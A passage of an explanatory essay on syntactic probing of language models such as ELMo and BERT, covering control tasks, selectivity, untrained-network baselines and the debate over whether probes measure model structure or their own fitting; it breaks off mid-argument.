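# Syntax Found by Linear Probes in Language Models: Model Mechanism or Product of Fitting?

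## What a syntactic probe is and what its accuracy might show

A syntactic probe is a small classifier that takes the numbers a language model computes while processing a sentence and predicts a grammatical property of a word, such as whether it is a noun or which other word it depends on. Researchers train the probe on sentences that linguists have labelled, without changing the language model. If the probe then labels new sentences correctly, researchers usually infer that the language model learned some syntax (the way words combine into sentences) during its own training, which involved no grammatical labels.

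Probes mostly label new sentences correctly. In *The Grammar of Transformers*, Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026) reviewed 337 articles on syntax in transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. Of the 147 studies that used probes, 85% reported recovering syntactic information. The reviewers acknowledge that publication bias may account for part of that figure. A larger problem is that the probe itself is trained on sentences labelled with the correct syntax, so some of the syntax in its output may come from that training and not from the language model.

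### One vector per word per layer

A neural language model represents each word as a vector, or list of numbers, which it transforms through a series of layers. An embedding is the vector the model computes for a word in its sentence at a given layer. Most of the classic probing experiments used embeddings from ELMo and BERT, two models from 2018.

Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018), in *Deep contextualized word representations*, built ELMo from two language models that process the same sentence in opposite directions. The left-to-right model predicts each word from the words before it, and the right-to-left model from the words after it. Every word starts with a vector that depends only on its spelling, so "play" has the same starting vector in every sentence. Two further layers then add information from the surrounding words. At each of these layers, ELMo joins 512 numbers from each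 model into an embedding of 1,024 numbers. Counting the starting layer, each word has three vectors, so a six-word sentence has 18.

A word's context affects which vectors are closest to its own. In GloVe, an older system with one fixed vector per word, the nearest neighbours of "play" include "playing", "football" and "multiplayer". Peters and colleagues found that ELMo's vector for "play" in a sentence about a Broadway play was closest to its vector for "play" in another sentence about the theatre. When the sentence was about a baseball play, the nearest neighbour came from another sentence about sport.

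BERT is a transformer that, during training, predicts words hidden from the text. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, designed it to use both left and right context in every layer. The smaller of its two original versions has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers. BERT and its successors split rarer words into pieces, each with its own vector, so experimenters have to combine these into one vector per word. A common way is to average them, as *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) does.

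GPT-type models process text only from left to right, so in "The dog slept", the vector for "slept" can reflect "dog", but the vector for "dog" cannot reflect "slept". These models dominate the newer studies, but 30% of the results that Graichen and colleagues collected are still about BERT itself, and 58% are about BERT or one of its variants.

### Tags, trees and treebanks

A part-of-speech tag gives the grammatical class of a word. A dependency tree attaches every word except the root to another word, called its head. The table shows "The dog slept on a mat" parsed under two annotation schemes, which produce mostly the same analysis.

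| Word | Tag | Head in Universal Dependencies | Head in the older Stanford scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | determiner | dog | dog |
| dog | noun | slept | slept |
| slept | verb | none (root) | none (root) |
| on | preposition | mat | slept |
| a | determiner | mat | mat |
| mat | noun | slept | on |

The two schemes treat the preposition differently. Universal Dependencies (UD) gives priority to links between content words, so "mat" attaches directly to "slept", and "on" attaches to "mat" as a marker. The older Stanford scheme links "slept" to "on" and "on" to "mat". Neither scheme is wrong, but the choice changes how far apart words are in the tree. "Dog" and "mat" are two steps apart in UD and three in the Stanford scheme.

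A treebank is a collection of sentences annotated in this way, and it provides the labels used to train and test a probe. The standard one for English is the Penn Treebank, whose most used portion is *Wall Street Journal* text. It has 45 tags, and its trees group words into nested phrases, so anyone who wants dependencies has to convert them. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) converted the trees with the Stanford scheme and trained their probes on 39,832 sentences.

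UD applies one annotation scheme across many languages. According to *Universal Dependencies v2* (2020), the annotation covers the division of text into words, dictionary forms, tags, features such as number or tense, and syntactic relations. The collection grew from 90 languages in that paper to 186 in the November 2025 release, according to Universal Dependencies' *Download UD treebanks*. Version 2.18, released in May 2026, holds about 2.3 million sentences (Universal Dependencies, 2026).

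### Training and testing the probe

The simplest probe for tags is logistic regression, which Hewitt and Liang write as

softmax(A*h* + b)

Here *h* is the embedding of one word, A is a grid of numbers with one row per tag, and b holds one extra number per tag. Multiplying a row of A by *h* and adding the matching number from b gives that tag a score. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. If there were only three tags and "dog" scored 2 for noun, 1 for verb and 0 for adjective, the probabilities would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

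To train the probe, researchers run the language model over the treebank's training sentences, save the vectors from one layer, and pair each vector with the correct tag. The training program computes a loss for each pair, the negative logarithm of the probability that the probe assigned to the correct tag (about 0.41 for "dog" above). It repeatedly adjusts A and b to reduce the loss, without changing the language model's weights. The researchers then test the probe on sentences not used in training. Accuracy is the share of words in those sentences that the probe tags correctly. Repeating the procedure on each layer shows where in the model the tags are easiest to read off.

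With ELMo's 1,024 numbers per word and 45 tags, A and b together contain 46,125 adjustable numbers, which is few by the standards of neural networks but not negligible.

A multilayer probe adds an intermediate step between embedding and tag. With one hidden layer, it computes softmax(W₂ g(W₁*h*)), where W₁ and W₂ are grids of adjustable numbers and g replaces every negative number with zero. With 1,000 intermediate values, the default in Hewitt and Liang's experiments, this probe has over a million adjustable numbers. It can also learn labels that logistic regression cannot, such as one that applies when exactly one of two features is present. No weighted sum of the two features can separate the cases where that label applies from those where it doesn't, but a multilayer probe can.

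Because a multilayer probe is so powerful, it is hard to tell when it succeeds whether the label was already in the vectors or the probe computed it from other information there. Advocates of linear probes therefore argue that a linear probe finds information that is easy to extract, while others reply that a model may well encode useful properties in a non-linear form. Hewitt and Liang note that, in the extreme case where the vectors preserve the whole sentence, a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. Similarly, an ordinary parser recovers syntax trees from plain text, and nobody takes this as evidence that the text itself encodes knowledge of grammar.

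Predicting heads takes a different probe, because the answer is another word in the same sentence. Hewitt and Liang's bilinear probe uses a single matrix A to score the embedding of "mat" against the embedding of each word in the sentence, then applies softmax to the scores. It predicts that the word with the highest probability is the head of "mat". The probe chooses each word's head separately, so its choices may not form a tree; two words could be each other's heads, for example.

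### Scoring a tree

The unlabelled attachment score (UAS) is the share of words with the correct head. The undirected version (UUAS) is the share of correct links, regardless of which end is the head. Suppose a probe returns the Stanford tree from the table and the answer key is UD. If we leave out the root, as Hewitt and Liang do, we have five words to mark. "The", "dog" and "a" have the right heads, while "on" and "mat" do not, so the UAS is 3 out of 5, or 60%. (Evaluations that also count the root would give 4 out of 6.) Both trees link "on" and "mat", but in opposite directions, so the UUAS is 4 out of 5, or 80%.

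UUAS is the natural score for a structural probe, which estimates how many steps apart two words are in the tree and so cannot tell head from dependent. It is also the more lenient of the two scores. Linking each word in the example to the next gets three of the five UD links right, so a UUAS of 60% is possible in this example without any knowledge of syntax.

### From accuracy to syntax

The ELMo paper contains an early version of the disputed inference. Peters and colleagues trained a linear classifier on ELMo's embeddings to predict Penn Treebank tags, and it reached 97.3% accuracy from the first context layer and 96.8% from the second. Purpose-built taggers of the time scored between 97.3% and 97.8%. The paper calls the experiment a "direct test" of the model's representations because the classifier was so small. Hewitt and Liang questioned this kind of inference the following year, asking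 "has the probe just learned the task?"

Inferring that a model works with syntax because a probe can predict syntax from its vectors involves two claims. The first is that the vectors hold grammatical structure, and not merely information from which a trained classifier can guess the labels. The second is that the model relies on that structure when it predicts words. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) divides the alternative explanations of high accuracy in the same way: either the model never uses the information, or the probe relied on memorisation and surface cues. For syntax, it helps to split these two explanations further, into four.

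**The probe may have memorised words.** "The" is almost always a determiner. If the embedding of "the" reveals which word it is, the probe can learn a lookup table from words to tags. It will then do well even on held-out sentences when they share common words with the training sentences. Control tasks measure how much a probe can memorise by training it to predict an arbitrary label assigned to each word.

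**The probe may have used cues that accompany syntax.** A word's head is often nearby, and some relations are far more common than others. A probe for parts of speech can use word frequency, which correlates with them (Barez, Wu and colleagues, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). Such cues do not explain everything. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) finds that probes do better on some relations than on others, and examines four possible reasons: the distance between head and dependent, the relation's frequency, its grammatical role, and the variety of words that fill it. It also finds that relations that linguistic theory treats as similar have similar curves of accuracy against distance. If only distance mattered, every relation should follow the same curve. The result suggests that probes pick up something about the type of relation, but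 leaves open whether the regularity belongs to the language or to the way transformers capture it.

**The annotation scheme shaped the result.** A probe trained on UD trees learns to produce UD trees. If the treebank attached "on" to "slept", the probe would learn that instead. A high score therefore shows that the model's vectors can be mapped onto the linguists' scheme, but not that the model itself divides up sentences that way. The scheme can also lower the score, since a model with a sensible structure of its own would be marked wrong wherever that structure differed from the treebank's.

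One way to investigate this is to test a probe on distinctions from outside the annotation scheme it was trained on. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* fits a structural probe to UD distances and then applies it to contrasts from Minimalist phase theory, a branch of Chomskyan syntax. The average probe distance between the relevant words shifts by roughly 0.1 to 0.5 depending on the type of sentence, against a baseline of 2 to 3. These effects are modest, and the distances still come from a probe trained on UD.

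**The information is present but unused.** In this case, the probe correctly identifies information in the vectors, but it is wrong to conclude that the model uses it. Barez and colleagues describe "leftover" information from earlier processing that no later computation uses. For example, a layer may encode that a noun is plural simply because the word's spelling made that information available, whether or not any later computation depends on it.

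A property is *decodable* if a probe can read it from the model's vectors, and *used* if the model's own output depends on it. Even very high accuracy from a very simple probe shows only that the property is decodable. To show that it is used, researchers need to intervene by changing the vectors while the model is running and checking whether its output changes. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) divides the literature the same way, into probing work on what models encode and causal work on what drives their behaviour.

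Graichen and colleagues found that only 19% of studies are causal, meaning that they intervene on the model. They also found that language models handle some grammatical phenomena clearly better than others in their output, but that probing studies report success at about the same rate for all of them. This mismatch should worry anyone who relies on probes alone.

Low accuracy is no more reliable as evidence than high accuracy, because the property may be encoded in a form that a linear probe cannot detect. Barez and colleagues therefore count "low accuracy, therefore not encoded" among the improper uses of probing.

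### Harding's three criteria

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), the philosopher Jacqueline Harding takes conditions that are widely accepted in the philosophy of cognitive science and turns them into tests of whether a language model *represents* a grammatical property. The tests apply to a component of the model, such as one layer's vectors, relative to some task the model performs.

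The vectors must carry information about the property. The test is whether someone can train a probe whose average loss on new examples stays below a set threshold. In information theory, the information that vectors *h* carry about a property Z is H(Z) − H(Z | *h*), the uncertainty about Z beforehand minus the uncertainty that remains once *h* is known. A probe's expected loss can never be lower than the remaining uncertainty, so the vectors must carry at least H(Z) minus that loss. For example, if a noun is equally likely to be singular or plural, the initial uncertainty is 1 bit. If a probe's expected loss is 0.2 bits, the vectors carry at least 0.8 bits.

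*Use* requires that the model draw on that information to perform its task. To test this, researchers alter the vectors so that they carry less information about the property but the same information about everything else, then check whether the output gets worse in the way one would expect. Harding borrows an example from a referee. After "the man with the children", a model gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If erasing the subject's number moves the two to 50% each, the model was using number. If the model instead gives "was" 99% and "were" 1%, its output has changed but still favours the singular verb just as strongly, so the result does not count as evidence of use.

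Harding's misrepresentation criterion requires that the vectors can get the property wrong. Harding imagines a version of BERT, trained to judge grammaticality, that rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room", perhaps because it treats "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, a researcher would shift the vector until probes classify "waltzes" as a noun, leaving everything else alone. If BERT now rates the sentence as more likely to be grammatical, the mistake lay in that representation. This test ties a particular error by the model to a particular wrong value inside it, which goes beyond showing that information is missing.

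All three tests use probes, but in the last two Harding uses them as stand-ins for the model's later layers, because nobody knows how those layers read a property from the vectors. Harding suggests that a plausible stand-in should be linear and no larger than it needs to be, though both restrictions are provisional. Strictly, an intervention should work on every plausible stand-in and disturb no other property, but no experiment can fully check this. If erasing grammatical number also damages the vectors' information about the sentence's parse, the model may fail because of that damage rather than the loss of number. Harding therefore treats the tests as an ideal that experiments approach to different degrees, and the criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation rather than a strict definition.

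Ordinary probing results are evidence only about Information, which is easy to satisfy for syntax. A vector that only identified its word would satisfy it for part-of-speech tags, since knowing that the word is "the" removes nearly all doubt about the tag.

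## Control tasks on ELMo: how much a linear probe can memorise

If a vector identifies its word, a probe can tag well just by learning each word's usual tag from the treebank. To measure how well a probe can do this way, Hewitt and Liang gave every word type (a vocabulary entry, as opposed to one occurrence of the word) an arbitrary label and trained probes to predict those labels from ELMo's vectors. A linear probe reached 71.2% accuracy.

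### Why a linear probe can fit arbitrary labels

Suppose a language model has a vocabulary of three words, and its vectors for "the", "dog" and "slept" are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). These vectors show which word is which and nothing more. Now hand out tags at random, so that "the" and "dog" become verbs and "slept" becomes a determiner. A linear probe with these weights gets every word right:

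| | the (1, 0, 0) | dog (0, 1, 0) | slept (0, 0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noun | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Verb | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Determiner | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Each vector contains a single 1, so multiplying the weights by it selects one column. "The" scores 0 for noun, 5 for verb and 0 for determiner, which softmax turns into a 99% probability of verb. Each word has its own column, so moving the fives can produce any of the other 26 possible labellings. The probe is 100% accurate even though the model's vectors only identify the words.

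ELMo's vectors have 1,024 numbers each, so a linear probe can fit any labels to 1,025 different vectors, unless those vectors all lie in one hyperplane.

Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, gave each word a random vector and trained a classifier with one hidden layer to predict Penn Treebank tags from it. The classifier reached about 90% accuracy. Giving each word its most frequent tag in the training data scores 89.9%, so the classifier had in effect memorised each word's usual tag.

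A linear probe can memorise only some of the labels once there are many more word types than dimensions. Suppose a fourth word, "mat", lies at (½, ½, 0), halfway between "the" and "dog". The probe's scores for "mat" are then the averages of its scores for those two words. Both were randomly assigned the label verb, so a probe that labels them correctly must also label "mat" a verb. If "mat" was assigned noun, no choice of weights gets all four words right.

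A real vocabulary is full of such conflicts. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, counted 8,282 word types in a treebank sample with only 43,124 training examples. There are eight times as many word types as dimensions in one of ELMo's context layers. For random yes-or-no labels, a linear classifier can usually fit up to about twice as many points as it has dimensions, but rarely many more. *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2020) proves that when some training labels are wrong, a linear classifier with enough dimensions per example will almost certainly fit those too.

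A linear probe on ELMo therefore can't memorise the whole vocabulary, but it can still get most tokens right if it memorises the very common words and gets the rare ones wrong. This is because its training loss is summed over word tokens (occurrences in text), and a small number of very common words make up a large share of any text.

ELMo computes a different vector for "dog" in every sentence, so the probe has to find something that all the "dog" vectors share. This is easier in layers that preserve the word's identity more clearly.

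### How Hewitt and Liang built the control tasks

A control task keeps the sentences and the set of possible answers from the linguistic task but replaces the correct answers with arbitrary ones. For tagging, Hewitt and Liang randomly assigned one of the 45 tags to each word type and used it for every occurrence of that word in the training and test sentences. If "play" were assigned the adverb tag, it would keep that tag as both a noun and a verb. They sampled tags according to their frequencies in the treebank, although they note that the exact distribution isn't crucial. They sampled separately even for related forms such as "plays" and "played", so knowing one word's label doesn't help predict another's.

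ELMo cannot have learned these labels during its own training, because Hewitt and Liang made them up. If a probe predicts them better than chance, the probe itself has learned them, using ELMo's vectors to identify each word.

Dependencies need a different control task because the right answer is a position in the sentence, and a fixed position such as "word 9" doesn't exist in shorter sentences. Hewitt and Liang instead gave each word type one of three rules, with equal probability: attach to itself, to the first word, or to the last word. In "The dog slept on a mat", the head of "dog" is "The" if "dog" drew the first-word rule, "mat" if it drew the last-word rule, and "dog" itself if it drew the self rule. The resulting attachments usually don't form a tree, but the real task doesn't require the probe to produce one either.

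The dependency version tests more than memory, because to follow the first-word rule a probe must remember that "dog" has this rule and also recognise from the vectors which word comes first. Guessing among three rules also succeeds more often than guessing among 45 tags. For both reasons, it makes little sense to compare control accuracy on tags with control accuracy on heads.

Even a probe that memorised every training label would score below 100%, because it could only guess the labels of words that never occur in the training sentences. The ceiling is the share of test tokens whose word type appeared in training, plus any correct guesses on the rest. *TnT*, a 2000 paper on a statistical tagger, reports that 2.9% of test tokens in the Penn Treebank are unseen words, which implies a ceiling of a little over 97%.

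Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the linguistic task minus its accuracy on the matching control task. A probe is selective if it learns the real labels well and the arbitrary ones badly.

### What the probes memorised

Hewitt and Liang ran most of their experiments on ELMo's first context layer. The table gives accuracy on held-out sentences in percent and selectivity in percentage points. The first three columns of numbers are for probes with the default settings of 1,000 units in each hidden layer and no restraint on the weights. The last two are for restrained versions of the same probes.

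| Probe | Real labels | Control labels | Selectivity | Selectivity with 0.4 dropout | Selectivity, hand-picked setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tags, linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 29.8 | 33.0 |
| Tags, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 4.1 | 16.6 |
| Tags, two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 | 3.4 | 15.4 |
| Heads, bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 | 16.7 | 7.9 |
| Heads, one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 | 0.7 | 6.2 |
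| Heads, two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 3.0 |

(The paper's prose gives the default bilinear probe a selectivity of 16.7, but in its results table that figure belongs to the version with dropout.)

The linear probe gets 97.2% of real tags right, and the probe with a hidden layer gets 97.3%. On arbitrary tags, the probe with a hidden layer gets 92.8%, which is more than 20 points above the linear probe and within about five points of the ceiling. Since it can memorise tags for nearly the whole vocabulary, its extra 0.1 points on real tags are poor evidence of anything in ELMo. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) found the same ranking in much newer models, with linear probes more selective than multilayer ones on average across 25 models.

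The linear probe also memorised a lot, scoring 71.2% on the control task, even though Peters and colleagues had considered this kind of classifier small enough for a direct test of ELMo.

Selectivity is a way to compare probes or sets of vectors with each other. A selectivity of 26.0 does not mean that 26 points of the 97.2 reflect syntax, because the control task measures how much the probe can memorise when there is nothing else to learn. The probe may memorise much less when the real tags follow a pattern that is easier to learn.

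Giving each word its most frequent tag is about 90% accurate, so only the last seven points or so depend on telling apart the uses of an ambiguous word such as "play" or on guessing the tags of unseen words. The tagger in *TnT* reached 96.7% two decades ago without a language model like ELMo. An accuracy of 97.2% would therefore be unremarkable for a tagger, and it is interesting only if the probe did not itself learn to tag.

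The scores for heads are harder to interpret. Selectivity is negative for the probe with one hidden layer, which learns the arbitrary rules slightly better than it learns English grammar. The control label may be easier to read from ELMo's vectors because it depends only on the word, whereas a word's head depends on the rest of the sentence, so the negative score does not show that the vectors lack information about heads. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, give this explanation for the negative selectivity they found for two properties of dependency trees in the newer Pythia models.

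The multilayer probes also beat the bilinear probe on real heads, by 3.3 and 4.9 points. Hewitt and Liang take this as a sign that ELMo's vectors contain some information about trees that a bilinear probe can't extract. Their restrained probes, which use the hand-picked settings, only partly support this. The probe with one hidden layer drops to 90.5%, just below the bilinear probe's 91.0%. The probe with two hidden layers still leads, at 92.8%, but its selectivity is only 3.0.

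### What memorisation can hide

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, a 2019 blog post on the same work, Hewitt uses a toy language to show how a probe can mislead. The language has three parts of speech, Q, R and S. A model marks each word with one of two symbols and gives R and S the same one. A probe given only these symbols would confuse R and S, and the researcher would correctly conclude that the model doesn't separate them. But real vectors also identify the word, so the probe can learn from the labelled examples which words are R and which are S. It will then separate R from S even though the model doesn't.

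Hewitt and Liang looked for signs of this in the probes' mistakes. They trained ten linear probes and ten with one hidden layer, then went through the errors by hand. The multilayer probes were better at deciding whether a word before a noun was an adjective or another noun, as in "rental equipment", where the treebank tag for "rental" is adjective. The linear probes were substantially better at singular proper nouns. In "Environmental Systems Co.", the multilayer probes tended to tag "Systems" as a plural proper noun, although the treebank tag is singular.

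They suggest, but did not test, that the multilayer probe picks up two separate signals, that the word looks plural and that it is part of a name, and combines them into a category that the probe itself creates. If they are right, the error came from this less selective probe and would have given a false picture of ELMo.

### Which restraints made probes more selective

Hewitt and Liang next tried to find versions of each probe that kept their accuracy on real labels but lost their ability to memorise.

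Shrinking the probe raised selectivity with little loss of tagging accuracy. When a probe with a hidden layer was cut from 1,000 hidden units to ten, its accuracy fell only from 97.3% to 97.2%, while its selectivity rose from 4.5 to 16.6. A linear probe has no hidden layer, but one can make it compress each vector to ten numbers before scoring the tags. This lowered its control accuracy from 71.2% to 64.0% and its accuracy on real tags by only 0.2 points. By this measure, the hidden layers of several hundred units that were common at the time were far larger than tagging required.

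Weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, helped most with heads. It raised the selectivity of the probe with one hidden layer from −0.7 to 6.2 and lowered its accuracy by 1.8 points. But it worked only within a narrow range of settings, which a researcher would be unlikely to find without a control task to guide the search.

Training on fewer sentences raised selectivity for tags. The proposed explanation is that a probe can learn a general pattern from a few hundred sentences, but has to see each word at least once to memorise its label. For heads, the smaller training sets reduced accuracy too much to be useful.

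Stopping the training early made little difference to tagging but did make the multilayer probes for heads more selective.

Dropout, the most popular restraint in probing studies, sets a random share of the numbers to zero at each training step. At the setting shown in the table, it slightly lowered the selectivity of the multilayer tagging probes, so the paper's abstract calls it ineffective for multilayer probes. Dropout helped the simpler probes. It more than doubled the selectivity of the bilinear probe, from 6.6 to 16.7, and raised its accuracy on real heads. The setting that Hewitt and Liang picked by hand reached a selectivity of only 7.9, although it was 0.6 points more accurate.

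Standard restraints don't reliably prevent memorisation because researchers normally use them to close the gap between accuracy on training data and accuracy on new data. Memorising word types doesn't create such a gap, since the same words appear in the test sentences with the same labels. A probe that only looks up each word's memorised label can therefore still score well on new sentences.

A heavily restricted probe may be the one that relies most on word identity, judging by Kunz and Kuhlmann's results with BERT. They trained small probes to name the relation between a word and its head, using either BERT's starting vectors, which contain almost no context, or the vectors from layer 6. With up to 1,024 training examples, the starting vectors gave better results, and layer 6 did better only with more. If layer 6 encoded syntax in an easily readable form, its advantage should have been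 greatest when the probe had very little to learn from. Kunz and Kuhlmann suspect that a probe with few examples learns the simplest clues, such as the fact that "the" attaches to a noun as its determiner, and that these clues are clearest in the starting vectors.

### Untrained networks

Running a probe on an untrained network also helps show what the probe itself contributes. Zhang and Bowman did this a year before control tasks existed. They used LSTMs, the type of network inside ELMo, which process a sentence one word at a time and carry forward a running summary. They trained some on language modelling and others on tasks such as translation, and left one with its random starting weights. A random LSTM still blends each word's vector with those of its neighbours, in a fixed but meaningless way.

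When trained on the full treebank, a multilayer probe on the untrained network tagged up to 93.8% of words correctly. The best of the trained language models reached 97.0%, only about three points higher.

The gap between the trained and untrained networks widened when Zhang and Bowman cut the probe's training data to 1%. The trained network still reached 94.8%, but the untrained one fell to 74.5%, which is worse than the 81.8% that the most-frequent-tag lookup scored on the same data. The gap also grew for supertags, a set of 1,327 detailed labels that encode how a word can combine with the words around it, from about 8 points to about 22.

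Zhang and Bowman suspected that, with enough training data, the probe on the untrained network was memorising combinations of neighbouring words along with their tags. They tested this by training probes to predict a neighbouring word from a word's vector, choosing among about 1,000 moderately common words. The untrained network did better at this than every trained one, so training had made the networks worse at preserving the exact words of the sentence, even though it made them better at supporting tags. Zhang and Bowman concluded that the trained models' advantage in tagging cannot come from memorised words. The result is good evidence for that, but it concerns only the gap in tagging between trained and untrained networks, which was small with the full treebank.

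Probes on an untrained BERT are also considerably less accurate than probes on the trained model, according to *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations* (2021).

### Comparing ELMo's two layers

Hewitt and Liang combined the two methods by measuring selectivity on a partly untrained network, a random LSTM run on top of ELMo's learned starting vectors. The learned vectors probably explain why this network scores higher than Zhang and Bowman's fully random one. The table compares Hewitt and Liang's network with ELMo's two context layers.

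| Vectors | Tags, linear probe: accuracy | Tags: selectivity | Heads, bilinear probe: accuracy | Heads: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random LSTM on ELMo's starting vectors | 96.3 | 20.6 | 79.9 | −4.3 |
| ELMo, first context layer | 97.2 | 26.0 | 89.7 | 6.7 |
| ELMo, second context layer | 96.6 | 31.4 | 84.5 | 6.2 |

(For heads on the first layer, the paper's two sets of results differ slightly, which is why 89.0 has become 89.7.)

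ELMo's training makes a clear difference for heads. The first context layer beats the random LSTM by almost ten points, a gap that should not appear if the probe relied only on ELMo's starting vectors and a random mixture of context. For tags, the same comparison gives a gap of 0.9 points.

Several studies had found that probes tag parts of speech slightly better from ELMo's first context layer than from its second. Hewitt and Liang proposed that this may be because the first layer is closer to the input and preserves word identity better, rather than because it represents parts of speech better, as the result seems to suggest. Knowing the word helps a lot with tagging. Their explanation is consistent with selectivity being 5.4 points higher on the second layer. It is also consistent with the results of Kunz and Kuhlmann, whose probes identified a word from its vector 81.5% of the time in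 the first layer and 72.9% in the second.

This did not settle the question, which *Designing and Interpreting Probes* describes as reopened. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) addressed it more directly in *Conditional probing*. They gave the probe two vectors for each word, the starting vector and the one from a context layer, and measured how much better it did than with the starting vector alone. A layer isn't penalised for having discarded the word's identity, because the probe can get that information from the starting vector.

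On detailed English tags, the first layer had previously led the second by 0.20 bits to 0.16. With the new method it led by only 0.21 to 0.20, so most of its advantage had come from word identity. But the second layer still did not overtake the first, despite its higher selectivity. For the names of dependency relations, the first layer kept a larger lead, of 1.00 bits to 0.87. A difference in selectivity between layers is a useful sign that their accuracies may not be comparable, but it is a poor guide to which layer holds more syntax.

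A similar problem affects comparisons with the random LSTM. With one hidden layer, the tagging probe reached 97.1% accuracy on the random LSTM and 97.0% on ELMo's second layer, so by accuracy alone the second layer seems to add nothing. Selectivity, however, was 1.6 on the random LSTM and 8.8 on the second layer, and Hewitt and Liang argue that a probe with less access to word identity must be relying on something ELMo had learned. The argument has some force, but the probe still got about 88% of the arbitrary labels right from ELMo's second layer, so it still had considerable access to word identity.

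The random LSTM also gives reason for caution about high selectivity. Its selectivity with a linear probe is 20.6, not far below the 26.0 of ELMo's first context layer, even though its context-processing part is untrained. A likely reason is that ELMo's starting vectors already place similar words close together. If nouns have similar vectors, a probe can learn "noun" for the whole group at once, whereas it has to learn arbitrary labels word by word. So a probe can be quite selective while using little more than a dictionary of word classes. Barez and colleagues take high selectivity as a sign that the vectors encode the property being probed. That may be true of word classes here, but it doesn't follow that the model has computed a word's role in a particular sentence.

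### Cues from neighbouring words

Control tasks test whether a probe could have succeeded by memorising a label for each word type, using only word identity from the model. If the probe does well on real labels and badly on arbitrary ones, memorisation becomes a much less plausible explanation. A linear tagging probe on ELMo can memorise a good deal, but clearly less than it would need to explain its score on the real labels.

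A control task's arbitrary labels depend only on the word itself, so the task cannot detect a probe that exploits the surrounding words. For example, "play" is usually a noun after "the" and a verb after "to". If the vector for "play" encodes the previous word, the probe can learn this pattern from the treebank and tag "play" correctly in both contexts, even if the model has no representation of nouns and verbs.

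ELMo's vectors contain a surprising amount of information about neighbouring words. Kunz and Kuhlmann trained probes to name a nearby word from a single vector, choosing among all 8,282 word types. From ELMo's first context layer, the probes named the previous word correctly 43.9% of the time and the next word 43.7%. Accuracy fell to 21.5% for words two away and 12.8% for words three away. The corresponding figures for the starting vectors were between about 6% and 12%. From BERT's best layer, the probes named the next word correctly 62.3% of the time. These figures are conservative estimates of what a tagging probe could use, because a near miss such as "plays" for "play" counts as an error here but might serve just as well for grammar.

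Under this rival explanation, which Kunz and Kuhlmann call the context-only hypothesis, the probe learns its task using only the identity of the neighbouring words. They argue that anyone who claims to have found syntax in a model's vectors should be able to rule this out, and that neither control tasks nor untrained networks can do so. Zhang and Bowman found that untrained networks preserve neighbouring words better than trained ones yet support worse tagging, which seems to refute the hypothesis. Kunz and Kuhlmann reply that a trained network may store a more usable summary of the same context, and that nobody understands the vectors well enough to exclude this.

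That answer is hard to refute, partly because the line between a usable summary of the context and a representation of syntax is unclear. If a network compresses "the", "a" and "my" into one signal that a noun is coming, many linguists would say it has learned something about determiners. The objection is strongest for tags, since one or two neighbouring words often determine the tag, and weaker for heads that are far away in the sentence, because the vectors preserve so little about distant words.

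Selectivity also does not show whether ELMo uses any of this information. Both of the accuracies it compares come from probes trained on ELMo's vectors, and neither measures ELMo's predictions of the next or previous word. Selectivity would be the same even if those predictions did not depend on parts of speech. Wang and colleagues pair each of their probes with a control task, but they still treat whether information can be decoded from a model and whether the model relies on it as separate questions.

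## The dispute over what control tasks measure

Hewitt and Liang advised researchers to prefer probes that are bad at memorising arbitrary labels. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) gave nearly the opposite advice, which was to use the most accurate probe available, however large. In their view, a probe should measure how much information the vectors carry about a grammatical label. On that definition, there is "no difference" between learning the task and finding structure in the vectors.

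### Why a better probe gives a better estimate

The argument starts from the same bound as Harding's information criterion. If T is a word's tag, R is its vector and H(T) is the uncertainty about the tag before seeing the vector, the information that R carries about T is

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − (the probe's expected loss)

The two sides differ by the average divergence between the probe's probabilities and the true ones, so a poor probe makes the right-hand side too small. In the English data that Pimentel and colleagues used, for example, the uncertainty about a tag is 3.61 bits. Their best probe on a multilingual version of BERT had a loss of 0.23 bits, so the vectors carry at least 3.38 bits of information about the tag. A weaker probe with a loss of 0.60 bits would give a lower bound of only 3.01 bits for the same vectors.

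On this view of what probes are for, control tasks penalise the wrong thing. Pimentel and colleagues point out that the ideal solution to the tagging control is a lookup table with no learned weights, which returns the label a word had in training, or the most common label if the word is new. They also object that the control task removes ambiguity, since "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but has only one control label. And they ask why probes should be penalised for memorising, given that learning words is a large part of learning a language.

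That last objection fails to distinguish what the probe memorises from what the language model has learned. If a probe memorises from the treebank that "the" is a determiner, that knowledge came from the annotators and is not evidence about the language model.

They also reinterpret Hewitt and Liang's "Environmental Systems Co." example, in which the less selective probe invented a category. They reply that a more accurate probe makes fewer mistakes overall, so it should mislead less often. But the two probes' accuracies, 97.3% and 97.2%, are too close to settle which one gives the truer picture of ELMo.

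### A sentence already contains its own syntax

Defining the goal as information has an awkward consequence, which Pimentel and colleagues proved themselves. Processing data cannot add information to it, a result known as the data-processing inequality. If S is the sentence and BERT(S) is the list of vectors computed from it, then

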